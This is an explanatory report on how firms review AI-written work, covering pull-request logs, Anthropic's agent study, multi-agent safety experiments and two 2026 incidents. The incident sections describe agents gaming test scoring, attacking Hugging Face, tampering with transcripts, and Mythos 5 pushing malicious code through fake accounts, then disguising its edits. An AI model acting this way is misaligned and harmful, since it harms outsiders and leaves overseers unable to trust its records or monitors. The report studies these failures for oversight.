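Several companies described employees passing unchecked AI work to colleagues. 虎嗅网's *A社曝光了一份AI整顿职场魔幻实录，请甩给你那位沉迷AI提效的老板* (2026), an article on a Chinese technology site, describes what one workplace called "Claude grenades". A few heavy users would send the IT team seven pages of AI-written instructions, or have Claude email the entire company. A colleague could need more than ten minutes to understand a message that took seconds to write. At another company, the chief investment officer found that an AI-generated financial forecast used outdated assumptions.

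Employees also built software that nobody around them could inspect. A quality inspector at a chemical plant, who had no programming experience, made a program to monitor filtration rates. The inspector may know what a normal filtration rate looks like, but would struggle to find a mistake in how the program calculates it. Some employees who were new to programming learned only from Claude that the language they were using was called Python. The operations director of a large law firm considered building a recruitment dashboard this way, but gave up the idea after working out what it would cost.

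Some employees hid their AI workflows from managers. One executive found that staff did not want to reveal how much time they were saving because they hoped to spend it walking their dogs. A company can't audit work properly if it doesn't know which work AI did. Employees can hide their AI use most easily where the official process hasn't changed and their names are still on the results.

All of this evidence comes from Anthropic's interviews with its own customers, and Anthropic benefits if companies conclude that they should reorganise around Claude. Faisal (2026), in *AI Isn't Firing People Yet*, notes that the interviews were anonymous and that the researchers chose companies for variety, not to represent the economy. The interviews would also have missed companies that tried Claude and dropped it. The complaint about checking is somewhat more credible because it is awkward for Anthropic,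 although "too much output" is also a fairly flattering criticism of a product.

### A software company that doubled its output

Better evidence on review comes from one company's logs. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at a mid-sized business software company from January 2024 to April 2026. A pull request is a proposed code change that colleagues can inspect before someone merges it into the product. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a target of using AI to double productivity, measured by merged pull requests per engineer, within twelve months. The company supplied the data but took no part in the analysis.

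It reached the target in the tenth month. The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. He and his colleagues compared each developer's output before and after starting to use AI, relative to other developers in the same months. They attribute an increase of about 1.5 times to developers' individual use of AI. The rest of the increase occurred across all developers at the same time, so the comparison can't show how much of it AI caused. The 1.5 figure is also uncertain, because developers chose when to start using the tools and how much to use them.

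The number of pull requests grew 3.1 times, but the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to review. The changes were also larger, with the median rising from 35 lines to 61. The table shows what happened to every 100 pull requests in early 2025 and to the 310 that had replaced them by April 2026, calculated from the published shares. The figures are approximate, and the last row overlaps with the others.

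| | Early 2025, out of 100 | April 2026, share | April 2026, out of 310 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person reviewed and commented | 39 | 21% | 65 |
| A person approved without comment | 50 | 50% | 155 |
| No person reviewed | 11 | 32% | 99 |
| An AI tool reviewed | 19 | 84% | 260 |

People commented on more pull requests than before because there were more reviewers, and the median reviewer still commented on about three a month. But these reviews covered a much smaller share of the work, and the number of changes that no person reviewed grew about ninefold.

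An approval without comment is hard to interpret, because the log looks the same whether the reviewer read every line and found nothing wrong or clicked through out of approval fatigue. The median reviewer's silent approvals roughly doubled while commented reviews stayed level, so most of the extra reviews left no evidence that the reviewer had thought about the work.

Review also became slower. He and colleagues compared pull requests that the company had labelled as AI-written with others by the same developer in the same month, adjusting for size. The AI-written ones took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to the merge. They attracted about 9% more human comments but no more rounds of revision. The time to merge includes waiting, so reviewers didn't necessarily spend 20% longer reading.

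The company had set a target for output, but its review process changed too. By the end of the study, the company attributed about 90% of its pull requests to AI, and an AI tool reviewed most of them. Late in the study, the company began accepting some changes based on AI review and automatic approval. This resembles the chaining model, in which human checks disappear once they become the expensive part of the work. It also recreates the problem of using one model for both writing and review if the reviewing tool makes the same mistakes as the tool that wrote the code.

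He and colleagues describe these company-wide review figures but do not claim to have isolated their cause. The company was also unusually favourable for AI, with unlimited tool budgets and many new code repositories, so its output gain is probably larger than most firms would see. The researchers recommend that companies set targets for how much people review and how thoroughly, decide in advance which changes can go without human review, and track the code that people no longer read.

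### Why a steady revert rate proves little

When a merged change causes trouble, developers can revert it, which means undoing it with another pull request. Reverts fell slightly as a share of all pull requests, and that share did not rise when individual developers took up AI. It should have risen if weaker review had let through many more bad changes.

This is reassuring about sudden disasters, but developers revert a change only after somebody notices a fault. Suppose that 3 of every 100 changes used to be faulty, and developers noticed and reverted 2 of them. Now 4 of every 100 are faulty, but developers still notice and revert only 2, because they know the code less well. The revert rate is still 2%, but out of 310 changes, about 12 are faulty and 6 stay in the product, compared with 1 out of 100 before. These numbers are invented, but nobody could rule them out from the company's logs.

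Developers can also deal with a bad change by writing a fix on top of it. Bug fixes per developer grew about 2.6 times, compared with 1.8 times for pull requests in general on the same measure. He and colleagues did not have the company's records of reported faults, so they could not tell whether these fixes repaired old code or new AI-written code. They found no difference in how often developers followed their AI-written changes with a fix or with a new feature within one or two weeks. But they could match fixes only to the same repository, not to the same file, and some faults take longer than two weeks to surface.

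Other research is divided on how AI affects code quality. One study of open-source projects that adopted the AI coding tool Cursor found that their code became more complex over time, a problem that would not show up in reverts. A controlled experiment found that later developers had no more trouble maintaining code written with AI than code written without it.

The rate of reversed payments would be an equally poor measure of how well an accounts department's reviewers were doing, because suppliers may not report an overpayment. Canaries, which are errors planted to test whether reviewers catch them, would be a better measure.

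### Agents waiting for people at Anthropic

Anthropic has reorganised its work around agents more thoroughly than most companies have. *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic* (Anthropic, 2025) reports an August 2025 survey of 132 of the company's engineers and researchers. More than half said they could "fully delegate" at most 20% of their work to Claude. Respondents tended to hand over tasks that were easy to verify, and some worried about losing the skills they needed to criticise Claude's code.

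A year later, the amount of agent work had become hard to keep up with. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026, agents directly guided by employees were working six times as many hours as the employees. That figure leaves out fully autonomous agents, according to 华尔街见闻's *Anthropic发布内部就业报告*, a Chinese news report. The study used logs of AI use, calendars, internal messages and hiring records, along with surveys and 17 interviews, so it relies more on measured data than the customer study does.

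Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’*, reports that 80% of the elapsed time in Claude sessions was spent waiting for a person. People were slower than the agents, but it doesn't follow that faster approvals would be an improvement. Leaving an agent idle for an hour while someone reviews its work carefully costs a firm little, and Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, observes that the study doesn't discuss whether keeping agents busy matters to the business.

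Anthropic's employees can't read everything their agents write. Wilmers and colleagues estimated how long it would take, assuming a reading speed of 250 words a minute. For non-technical staff as a whole, it came to about half the working week. Hochstein gives the figures by department:

| Department | Hours to read one week of agent output | Share of a 40-hour week |
|---|---|---|
| Marketing and communications | 12 | 30% |
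| Legal, policy and trust | 26 | 65% |
| Finance and accounting | 43 | 108% |
| Engineering and research | 424 | 1,060% |

A week has only 168 hours, so no engineer could finish the reading even by working day and night. Nobody needs to read all of it, though. In the tests of the HANSEL tool, only a quarter of an agent's steps contained anything needed to verify the answer. If the same were true here and a tool could find that quarter reliably, finance staff would have about 11 hours of reading a week, which is feasible, but engineers would still have 106. These estimates also assume a prose-reading speed of 250 words a minute, and comparing an invoice with a delivery record takes longer than reading either.

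Employees responded by managing their agents. The share of interactive Claude sessions spent on this "meta-work" rose from 10% to 22%, though this is a share of sessions, not of working time. Hochstein describes methods such as having one agent review another's output, giving agents performance reviews, and using an agent to sort requests from other agents. The sorting matters because agents are bad at conveying urgency. One engineer compared them to children who ask for help with a juice box as urgently as they would for a cut finger.

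If a sorting agent ranks a suspicious change of bank details below forty routine questions, the person may never get to it. The company then has to check the sorting agent as well, and its mistakes are hard to see because they are in items nobody looked at.

According to *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026), a Korean summary, Anthropic's researchers also compared 192 engineers who had adopted agents with 74 who had not, and found no difference in how often developers deleted or reverted agent-written and human-written code. As at the software company, deletions and reversions reveal little about faults that nobody has noticed, and engineers did not adopt agents at random.

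Outside researchers have questioned the study's motives and framing. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says AI Agents Cut Its Entry-Level Hiring* (2026) relays their doubts from the Guardian, which noted that Anthropic might soon list on the stock market. Axios' *Anthropic study says job impact is more evolution than apocalypse* (2026) had already pointed out, when discussing earlier research, that the company has an interest in portraying its technology as revolutionary. A high ratio of agent hours to human hours serves that interest, as does the reading estimate. But anyone can redo the estimate's arithmetic, and the conclusion for engineers would hold even if the estimate were far off.

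### People leave more records as agents write more than anyone can read

Wilmers and colleagues write that when a workplace relies heavily on AI, anything people settle privately, by direct message or in an unlogged meeting, becomes "invisible, confusing, and discouraged". An agent can use only the information it can reach, so it can't use a decision made in conversation until somebody writes it down. Employees therefore have a practical reason to work in channels that agents can read.

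Asking questions in a shared channel, so that the agent can pick up the replies, could help an auditor a great deal. An approver who wanted to know about the 20 missing valves might once have phoned the warehouse, leaving no record of the answer. In a shared channel, the question, the answer and the time are still there six months later. A company that put a drop-in agent into the clerk's job and otherwise carried on as usual would have less reason to replace the phone calls.

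People's work becomes easier to reconstruct, but agents produce far more text than anyone can read. A fuller record doesn't help an approver who has to decide today unless somebody has picked out the relevant part.

The record of human work may have gaps too. The median Anthropic employee spent 20% more time in meetings than a year earlier, partly because the company had grown. People seem to be using that time for coordination and decisions, where an auditor would most want to know who argued for what. If nobody takes notes, the company will have little record of why people made a decision, even though it will have a complete log of how an agent carried it out.

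Employees may dislike being easier to monitor. 虎嗅网 reports that supervisors at one company in the customer study used AI-generated reports on workload and error rates to ask staff why their efficiency had dropped. People who expect such questions may speak more guardedly or move the conversation to where it isn't recorded. A company that wants honest records for oversight would benefit from limiting how it uses them to judge staff.

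### Where future reviewers will come from

Reviewing agents' work takes judgement that people have usually acquired by doing the work themselves. At Anthropic, the junior share of new technical hires fell from 27% in early 2025 to 9% in 2026, and hiring managers now put more weight on autonomy and judgement. That makes sense for a company that needs reviewers now. But Hochstein points out that senior engineers have to start as juniors, and an industry that stops hiring juniors will eventually run out of senior engineers.

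One law firm in the customer study is a rare example of a firm redesigning a review step to train the people who will later do the reviewing. AI can now draft some of the documents that junior lawyers used to write, so the firm's junior and senior lawyers review the AI's drafts together. The junior lawyer hears what the senior one objects to and why. This takes more of the senior lawyer's time than reviewing alone, and the study did not measure whether the juniors learn as much as they would from writing the drafts.

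### How many firms have redesigned their work

Figures on AI use are easy to find, but they don't show how many firms have rebuilt a process around AI. In surveys cited by He and colleagues, over 70% of developers used AI daily in 2026 and 90% had adopted it in some form by 2025. A developer who asks a chatbot to explain error messages every day would count towards both figures, even if the firm's process hadn't changed.

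Anthropic's *The 2026 State of AI Agents Report* comes closer to measuring redesign. In its survey, 57% of organisations used agents for workflows with several stages, and 16% used them for processes that crossed departments or ran from end to end. Neither figure measures redesign, though. An agent that replaces a clerk and reads an invoice, looks up the order and enters the payment carries out the same multi-stage workflow as the clerk did. A process can also cross three departments and keep all its old forms and approvals. This is another vendor survey, and Anthropic uses the figures to argue that companies should do more with agents.

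Most of the field evidence that He and colleagues review comes from studies of people using AI tools, and the results vary widely. Developers in controlled experiments finished isolated tasks 21 to 56% faster, while experienced open-source developers took 19% longer. Among 16,223 Microsoft engineers, individuals produced about 40% more pull requests in the weeks when they used AI most. These studies measured speed and output, so they can't show whether rebuilding a process works better than adding a tool to the old one. But research on earlier computer systems independently supports what Anthropic's customers said. It found that investments in information technology raised productivity only when firms also reorganised workflows, added new skills and made decision-making more decentralised.

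Managers may not be able to say reliably whether they have redesigned anything. The software company measured success by the number of merged pull requests, which showed the doubling but not the shift from human to automated review. A manager who watched only that number could have said in good faith that the engineers were doing the same job faster. Researchers would learn more by asking what share of the work a person inspected before it went out, and what that share was a year earlier.

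## Teams of agents: experiments and two incidents

A company that rebuilds a process may hand it to several agents that pass work to one another with no person in between. One agent might read suppliers' invoices, another match them against deliveries, and a third answer complaints. Such a team changes the roles and the order of steps. It often changes the interface too, because agents can exchange messages and files instead of filling in forms.

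The person in charge then has much more to read. Nine agents that can all write to each other form 36 pairs, and each agent also produces its own trace. Responsibility is also harder to assign because, as with the two men loading cargo in the economists' example, a bad result doesn't show who caused it, and sometimes no single agent did.

### Faults between agents

Suppose the supplier bills the 120 valves as "6 boxes", with 20 valves to a box, and the warehouse counts 100 valves. The reading agent passes on the number 6. The matching agent checks that the company received at least as many items as the supplier billed for, sees that 100 is more than 6, and sends through a payment of $5,400 instead of $4,500. Because the first agent copied the invoice correctly and the second applied its rule correctly, a reviewer who read either trace alone would probably find nothing wrong.

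Experiments have produced group failures that are just as hard to see in any one agent. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), groups of nine agents chose between services. In some groups, all nine agents received the same random number; in others, each agent received a different one. Across the experiment, both kinds of group received the same numbers overall and chose each service at nearly the same rate, but the groups whose agents had different numbers wasted less capacity. Nobody could have found the cause by judging the agents' choices one at a time.

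Agents that share a model may also react identically to the same news. *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (2026) reports an experiment in which people and agents received the same traffic warning. Of the 240 people, 129 averaged less than 60 minutes per journey, and no agent did. The researchers attribute the agents' results to the combination of identical models and shared information, since people's habits varied enough to spread them across the roads.

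### One manager and eight programmers

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a team of agents acts as safely as one agent running on the same model. In the basic team, a project manager agent split the task into eight parts and gave one to each of eight programmer agents. The programmers could not message each other.

In one task, the agents wrote a program to decide which intensive care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000, discharging one cost $500, and missing a case was fatal. Their instructions were to catch at least 95% of cases and spend at most $1,000 per patient on average. No program could do both, because 28 of the 100 patients in the final test had sepsis and the budget would pay for treating only 14. The agents therefore had to choose between staying within budget and saving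 more patients. In a second task, they built a news recommender and had to choose between attracting readers and avoiding misinformation.

Srinivasan and colleagues ran each arrangement about 30 times on each of five Claude models. The table shows how far the basic team's safety score fell below the single agent's, in percentage points:

| Model | Sepsis | News |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 59 | 3 |
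| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36 | 17 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 35 | 12 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1 | 14 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 5 | 15 |

The safety score for sepsis is the share of cases caught, so a 59-point gap means the team's program missed 16 or 17 more of the 28 patients. Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, had the largest gap on one task and the smallest on the other. A company that tested a single agent, or a team on different work, would have had little idea what to expect.

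### Nobody's job to check

Srinivasan and colleagues suspected diffusion of responsibility, in which members of a group each do less to prevent a harm than they would alone. They had an AI model read the transcripts and record whether any agent ran the finished program on real data, whether any saw it miss patients, and whether any tried to fix it. With Mythos Preview, teams did all three less often than single agents. Some agents that saw the harm said another agent should deal with it, argued that it was acceptable, or ignored it.

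The single agent scored 24 points higher than the team on the sepsis task, averaged over the five models. When the researchers accounted for the three behaviours, the difference fell to 4 points. On the news task, the same adjustment only reduced the difference from 12 points to 10, so something else must explain most of it. Even the sepsis result doesn't prove that the behaviours caused the difference, because the researchers observed them and did not assign them at random.

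They did assign the remedies at random, which makes that evidence stronger. One remedy made a programmer the safety lead, responsible for the whole system and free to change anyone's work. In another, the manager wrote a document setting out the system's safety requirements before dividing up the task. The table shows the gain over the basic team in percentage points, again averaged over the models:

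| Arrangement | Sepsis | News |
|---|---|---|
| Group chat for all nine agents | 12.5 | 4.3 |
| Safety document | 15.2 | 5.3 |
| Safety lead | 26.4 | 1.5 |
| Safety lead and document | 31.8 | 8.5 |
| Single agent instead of a team | 24.1 | 12.4 |

The lead made a large difference on sepsis but no reliable difference on news, while the combination was the most dependable remedy on both tasks. The document seems to have worked differently from the lead. The researchers infer that it made each agent more cautious, as it didn't make agents test the program more often. Extra caution has a drawback here, because a program can catch more cases only by treating more people.

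Having agents review one another's work did not reliably help. Srinivasan and colleagues tried separate reviewers, programmers who reviewed each other, and review by the manager, each with and without instructions to consider the safety of the whole system. A reviewer who sees one part at a time may approve eight sound parts of a program that misses patients, but that doesn't explain why the broader instructions failed too.

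### Whether agents need human roles

The failing team already had human roles, with a manager and eight specialists, like many software departments. The specialists' narrow jobs probably contributed to the problem. But Srinivasan and colleagues point out that users often want an agent to stay within its assigned task, since an agent that changes other people's work uninvited can also do damage.

The safety lead was different because it was responsible for the result and had the authority to change it. On the sepsis task, telling every programmer that it was personally responsible for safety did not close the gap, and neither did telling programmers to report concerns to the manager. A human-style role can therefore be useful inside a rebuilt process, but copying an organisation chart may also copy the gaps between jobs.

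Schneier on Security's *AI & Humans* (2026) suggests that management methods might carry over to agents because developers have used human feedback to train them and human teams as a model for organising them. On ten consulting tasks with Claude Opus 4.1, an independent ethics lead raised the team's ethics score above that of a single agent, although another Claude model did the scoring.

A lead and a short safety document give a human overseer an obvious place to start reading. But the experiment measured what the teams produced, and no person tried to supervise them. The lead also ran on the same model as the other agents, so it may have shared their blind spots. A company could build part of the lead's job into the process by automatically testing every finished program on cases with known answers, though someone would still have to act on a bad result.

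Using one agent would avoid the problem, but companies have a reason to want teams. *AI Organizations Are More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), which Srinivasan and colleagues built on, found that teams did better than single agents on business goals.

### When every person has an agent

Teams can also form without anyone designing them, when employees send their own agents to use the same budget or calendar. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared this arrangement with a single coordinating agent that served everyone, using 77 scenarios. Separate agents produced worse results for the group in all four simulated settings.

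In one setting, researchers' agents shared a computing budget that could not cover all their jobs. With Claude Opus 5, the coordinator achieved 64% of the best possible value, while the team achieved 30%. A smaller share of agents took part as teams grew. With Claude Sonnet 5, 66% of agents in teams of four did anything, compared with 10% in teams of sixteen, and agents that do nothing leave an overseer very little to examine.

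In a simulated clinic, Opus 5 agents booked urgent patients more successfully when they could not message each other (81.0% against 69.5%), perhaps because they could still read shared patient notes. When patients' details arrived over several calls and the team failed to book someone in time, at least one agent had all the relevant facts by the end in 80% of cases, so missing information often wasn't the problem.

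A team lead improved the results in the budget setting. In the clinic, stricter booking instructions for every agent raised Opus 5's success rate from 70.5% to 95.3%, compared with 84.3% when a coordinator was added. When agents had to agree on which software changes to release first, telling all of them the priorities worked about as well for Opus 5 as adding a lead. These teams lacked a shared order of priority, which a company can supply by assigning a lead or by putting the priorities in every agent's instructions.

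### 1,200 agents and a message board

In July 2026, OpenAI ran a cybersecurity test with tens of thousands of agents, each of which was supposed to work alone. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated the agents' behaviour with a researcher from Redwood Research. Their *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents communicated on an unsanctioned message board, sending more than 70,000 messages and files in five days. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the test's automatic scoring worked so that they could fool it.

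Many of these agents had tasks that were impossible because of a mistake in the test. They divided up the work of cheating much as a company might, so roles evidently help a group of agents pursue bad goals as well as good ones. One agent sent hundreds of assignments to others, who often passed parts of them on. Others recruited volunteers for experiments that could make them fail their own tasks. The agents also developed terms for who owned a piece of work and who could veto it.

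Being in a group also seems to have weakened individual agents' restraint. Of the 533 agents already active on the board, over 90% quickly joined the attack, although agents recognised in their reasoning that it was outside their task. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes an agent that cited its peers' actions as a reason to continue. Unlike the agents in Srinivasan and colleagues' teams, which failed to prevent a harm, these agents joined in causing one.

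The attack began on 11 July. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its systems on 19 July and connected it to Hugging Face the next day, according to *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*, a commentary on the company's own report. Reading the board at ten seconds a message would have taken one person almost five working weeks.

### Fake accounts and a careful maintainer

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, also had an incident later that month. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a cybersecurity challenge in which agents had to find protected data on a simulated network. In ten runs, agents took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. In the worst case, Anthropic's Mythos 5 offered malicious code to a real open-source project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer into accepting it. When someone challenged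 the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless.

The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm. Ordinary human review had worked, even though the reviewer was dealing with invented colleagues. Giving a company's own agents separate identities would not have protected the maintainer, because this agent created its own accounts on somebody else's website. One agent also left messages and accounts that agents in later runs found and used, so the runs were not fully separate.

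AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system on 28 July, three days after the unsanctioned behaviour began, and stopped all the runs within an hour. The alert came from general network monitoring. AISI had no monitoring designed to watch what the agents were doing during the test.

### Reconstructing what happened

| | OpenAI's agents | AISI's test |
|---|---|---|
| From first attack to detection | 8 days | 3 days |
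| Main records | About 1,300 transcripts with reasoning, and the message board | Transcripts of 122 runs, with reasoning |
| Detailed outside or follow-up report | 26 August | 23 October |
| Important open question | Whether agents altered records in ways nobody noticed | Whether Mythos 5 believed its targets were simulated |

The message board that let OpenAI's agents coordinate also gave three investigators from METR and Redwood a timeline of who had asked whom to do what, but they still needed the transcripts to learn why agents had joined in. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and used about $400,000 worth of computing to analyse the records. They relied heavily on AI agents, which were often unreliable. They found that between 20% and about 50% of OpenAI's agents had shown an interest in tampering with their transcripts or the scoring, depending on how strictly such interest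 was defined.

Some agents succeeded in altering their transcripts. About 7% of the transcripts did not fully match what the agent had done. The alterations METR found were small tests, but it could not rule out subtler ones. A company should therefore store transcripts where agents cannot change them, and compare them with records that someone else keeps.

METR could not explain why many of the agents' runs ended at the same moment on 12 July. Its agreement with OpenAI excluded earlier incidents in training and a later break-in to OpenAI's systems. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI's report covers the events before and after the attack, but METR did not check that account.

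AISI had fewer runs to read, and could investigate why the agent acted as it did. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the incident in a simulation and changed what the agent knew, as an auditor could do with a disputed payment. They supplied as many as 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. Mythos 5 continued the attack in every one of these replays. When they also explicitly told it not to attack, it continued in 3 of 25.

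When asked directly in the same circumstances, the model often said that an attack would harm a real person. An overseer who interviewed the agent would have got a reassuring answer that did not predict its behaviour. Its written reasoning was also a poor guide, because it often gave invalid reasons for treating the maintainer as simulated. For example, it treated a file meant for AI coding assistants as evidence that the maintainer was an AI, although many human programmers use such assistants.

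Järviniemi and colleagues call this motivated reasoning and warn that it can mislead automated monitors. In a similar incident at Anthropic, the company's monitor would probably not have flagged the behaviour because the model's reasoning made it look justified. The investigators could read the full reasoning, which business customers often can't, but they still had to infer what the model believed from its statements, and they lacked information about its training that might have explained the behaviour.

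Such cases are also hard to find in old records. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 141,000 transcripts that found three incidents but missed a fourth, from January, because it overlooked some runs with internet access. The January transcript had existed for months before anyone knew it was important. Anthropic then searched 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the first scan flagged. This second search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

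### From security tests to ordinary offices

Neither incident gives a rate that a company could apply to its own agents. Ten of AISI's 122 runs (about 8%) went wrong, but the agents were trying to break into a network, and they had internet access and ran with the developers' cybersecurity filters switched off. AISI says the tested configurations are not commercially available. An invoice agent has a different goal and normally has fewer tools that could cause harm.

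The incidents also can't show whether a drop-in agent would have been safer than a team, because nobody gave the same work to both, and in each case the agents made connections their operators had not planned. The experiments by Srinivasan and Paliskara and their colleagues are better evidence on how to organise agents, although they used simulated tasks.

An office could still reproduce one of the conditions by giving an agent a task it can't complete honestly, such as closing every open invoice by Friday when a delivery record no longer exists. AISI thinks near-impossible tasks encourage agents to break rules, but some of its agents did so even when they had what they needed to solve the challenge properly. A company would have to test whether an invoice agent would invent the missing record, ask for help or stop.

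Newer models may behave better. In 100 simulated security challenges, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, while Claude Opus 5.5 never did. But the later Anthropic models were also much more likely to suspect that their behaviour was being tested. Järviniemi and colleagues could not tell how much of the improvement would remain in real work.

### Reading messages between agents

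Agents that mostly write to each other might develop ways of communicating that people can't follow. The messages METR published from OpenAI's agents are strings of capital letters, abbreviations and agents' names joined by underscores, but a patient reader can still work out most of the requests in them.

Understanding the group's vocabulary took longer. METR's investigators first thought that a term used throughout the messages meant a phase of a project. They learned only on their third visit that it was an agent's name. Their AI classifier also had trouble distinguishing attempts to trick the scoring from attempts to alter logs, so the investigators counted the two together.

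These are signs of jargon rather than a secret language. METR did not measure what share of the messages a person could understand. A company could measure this for its own agents by giving a sample of their messages to an employee from another team and asking what the agents had agreed on, which agent was supposed to act, and whether it did.
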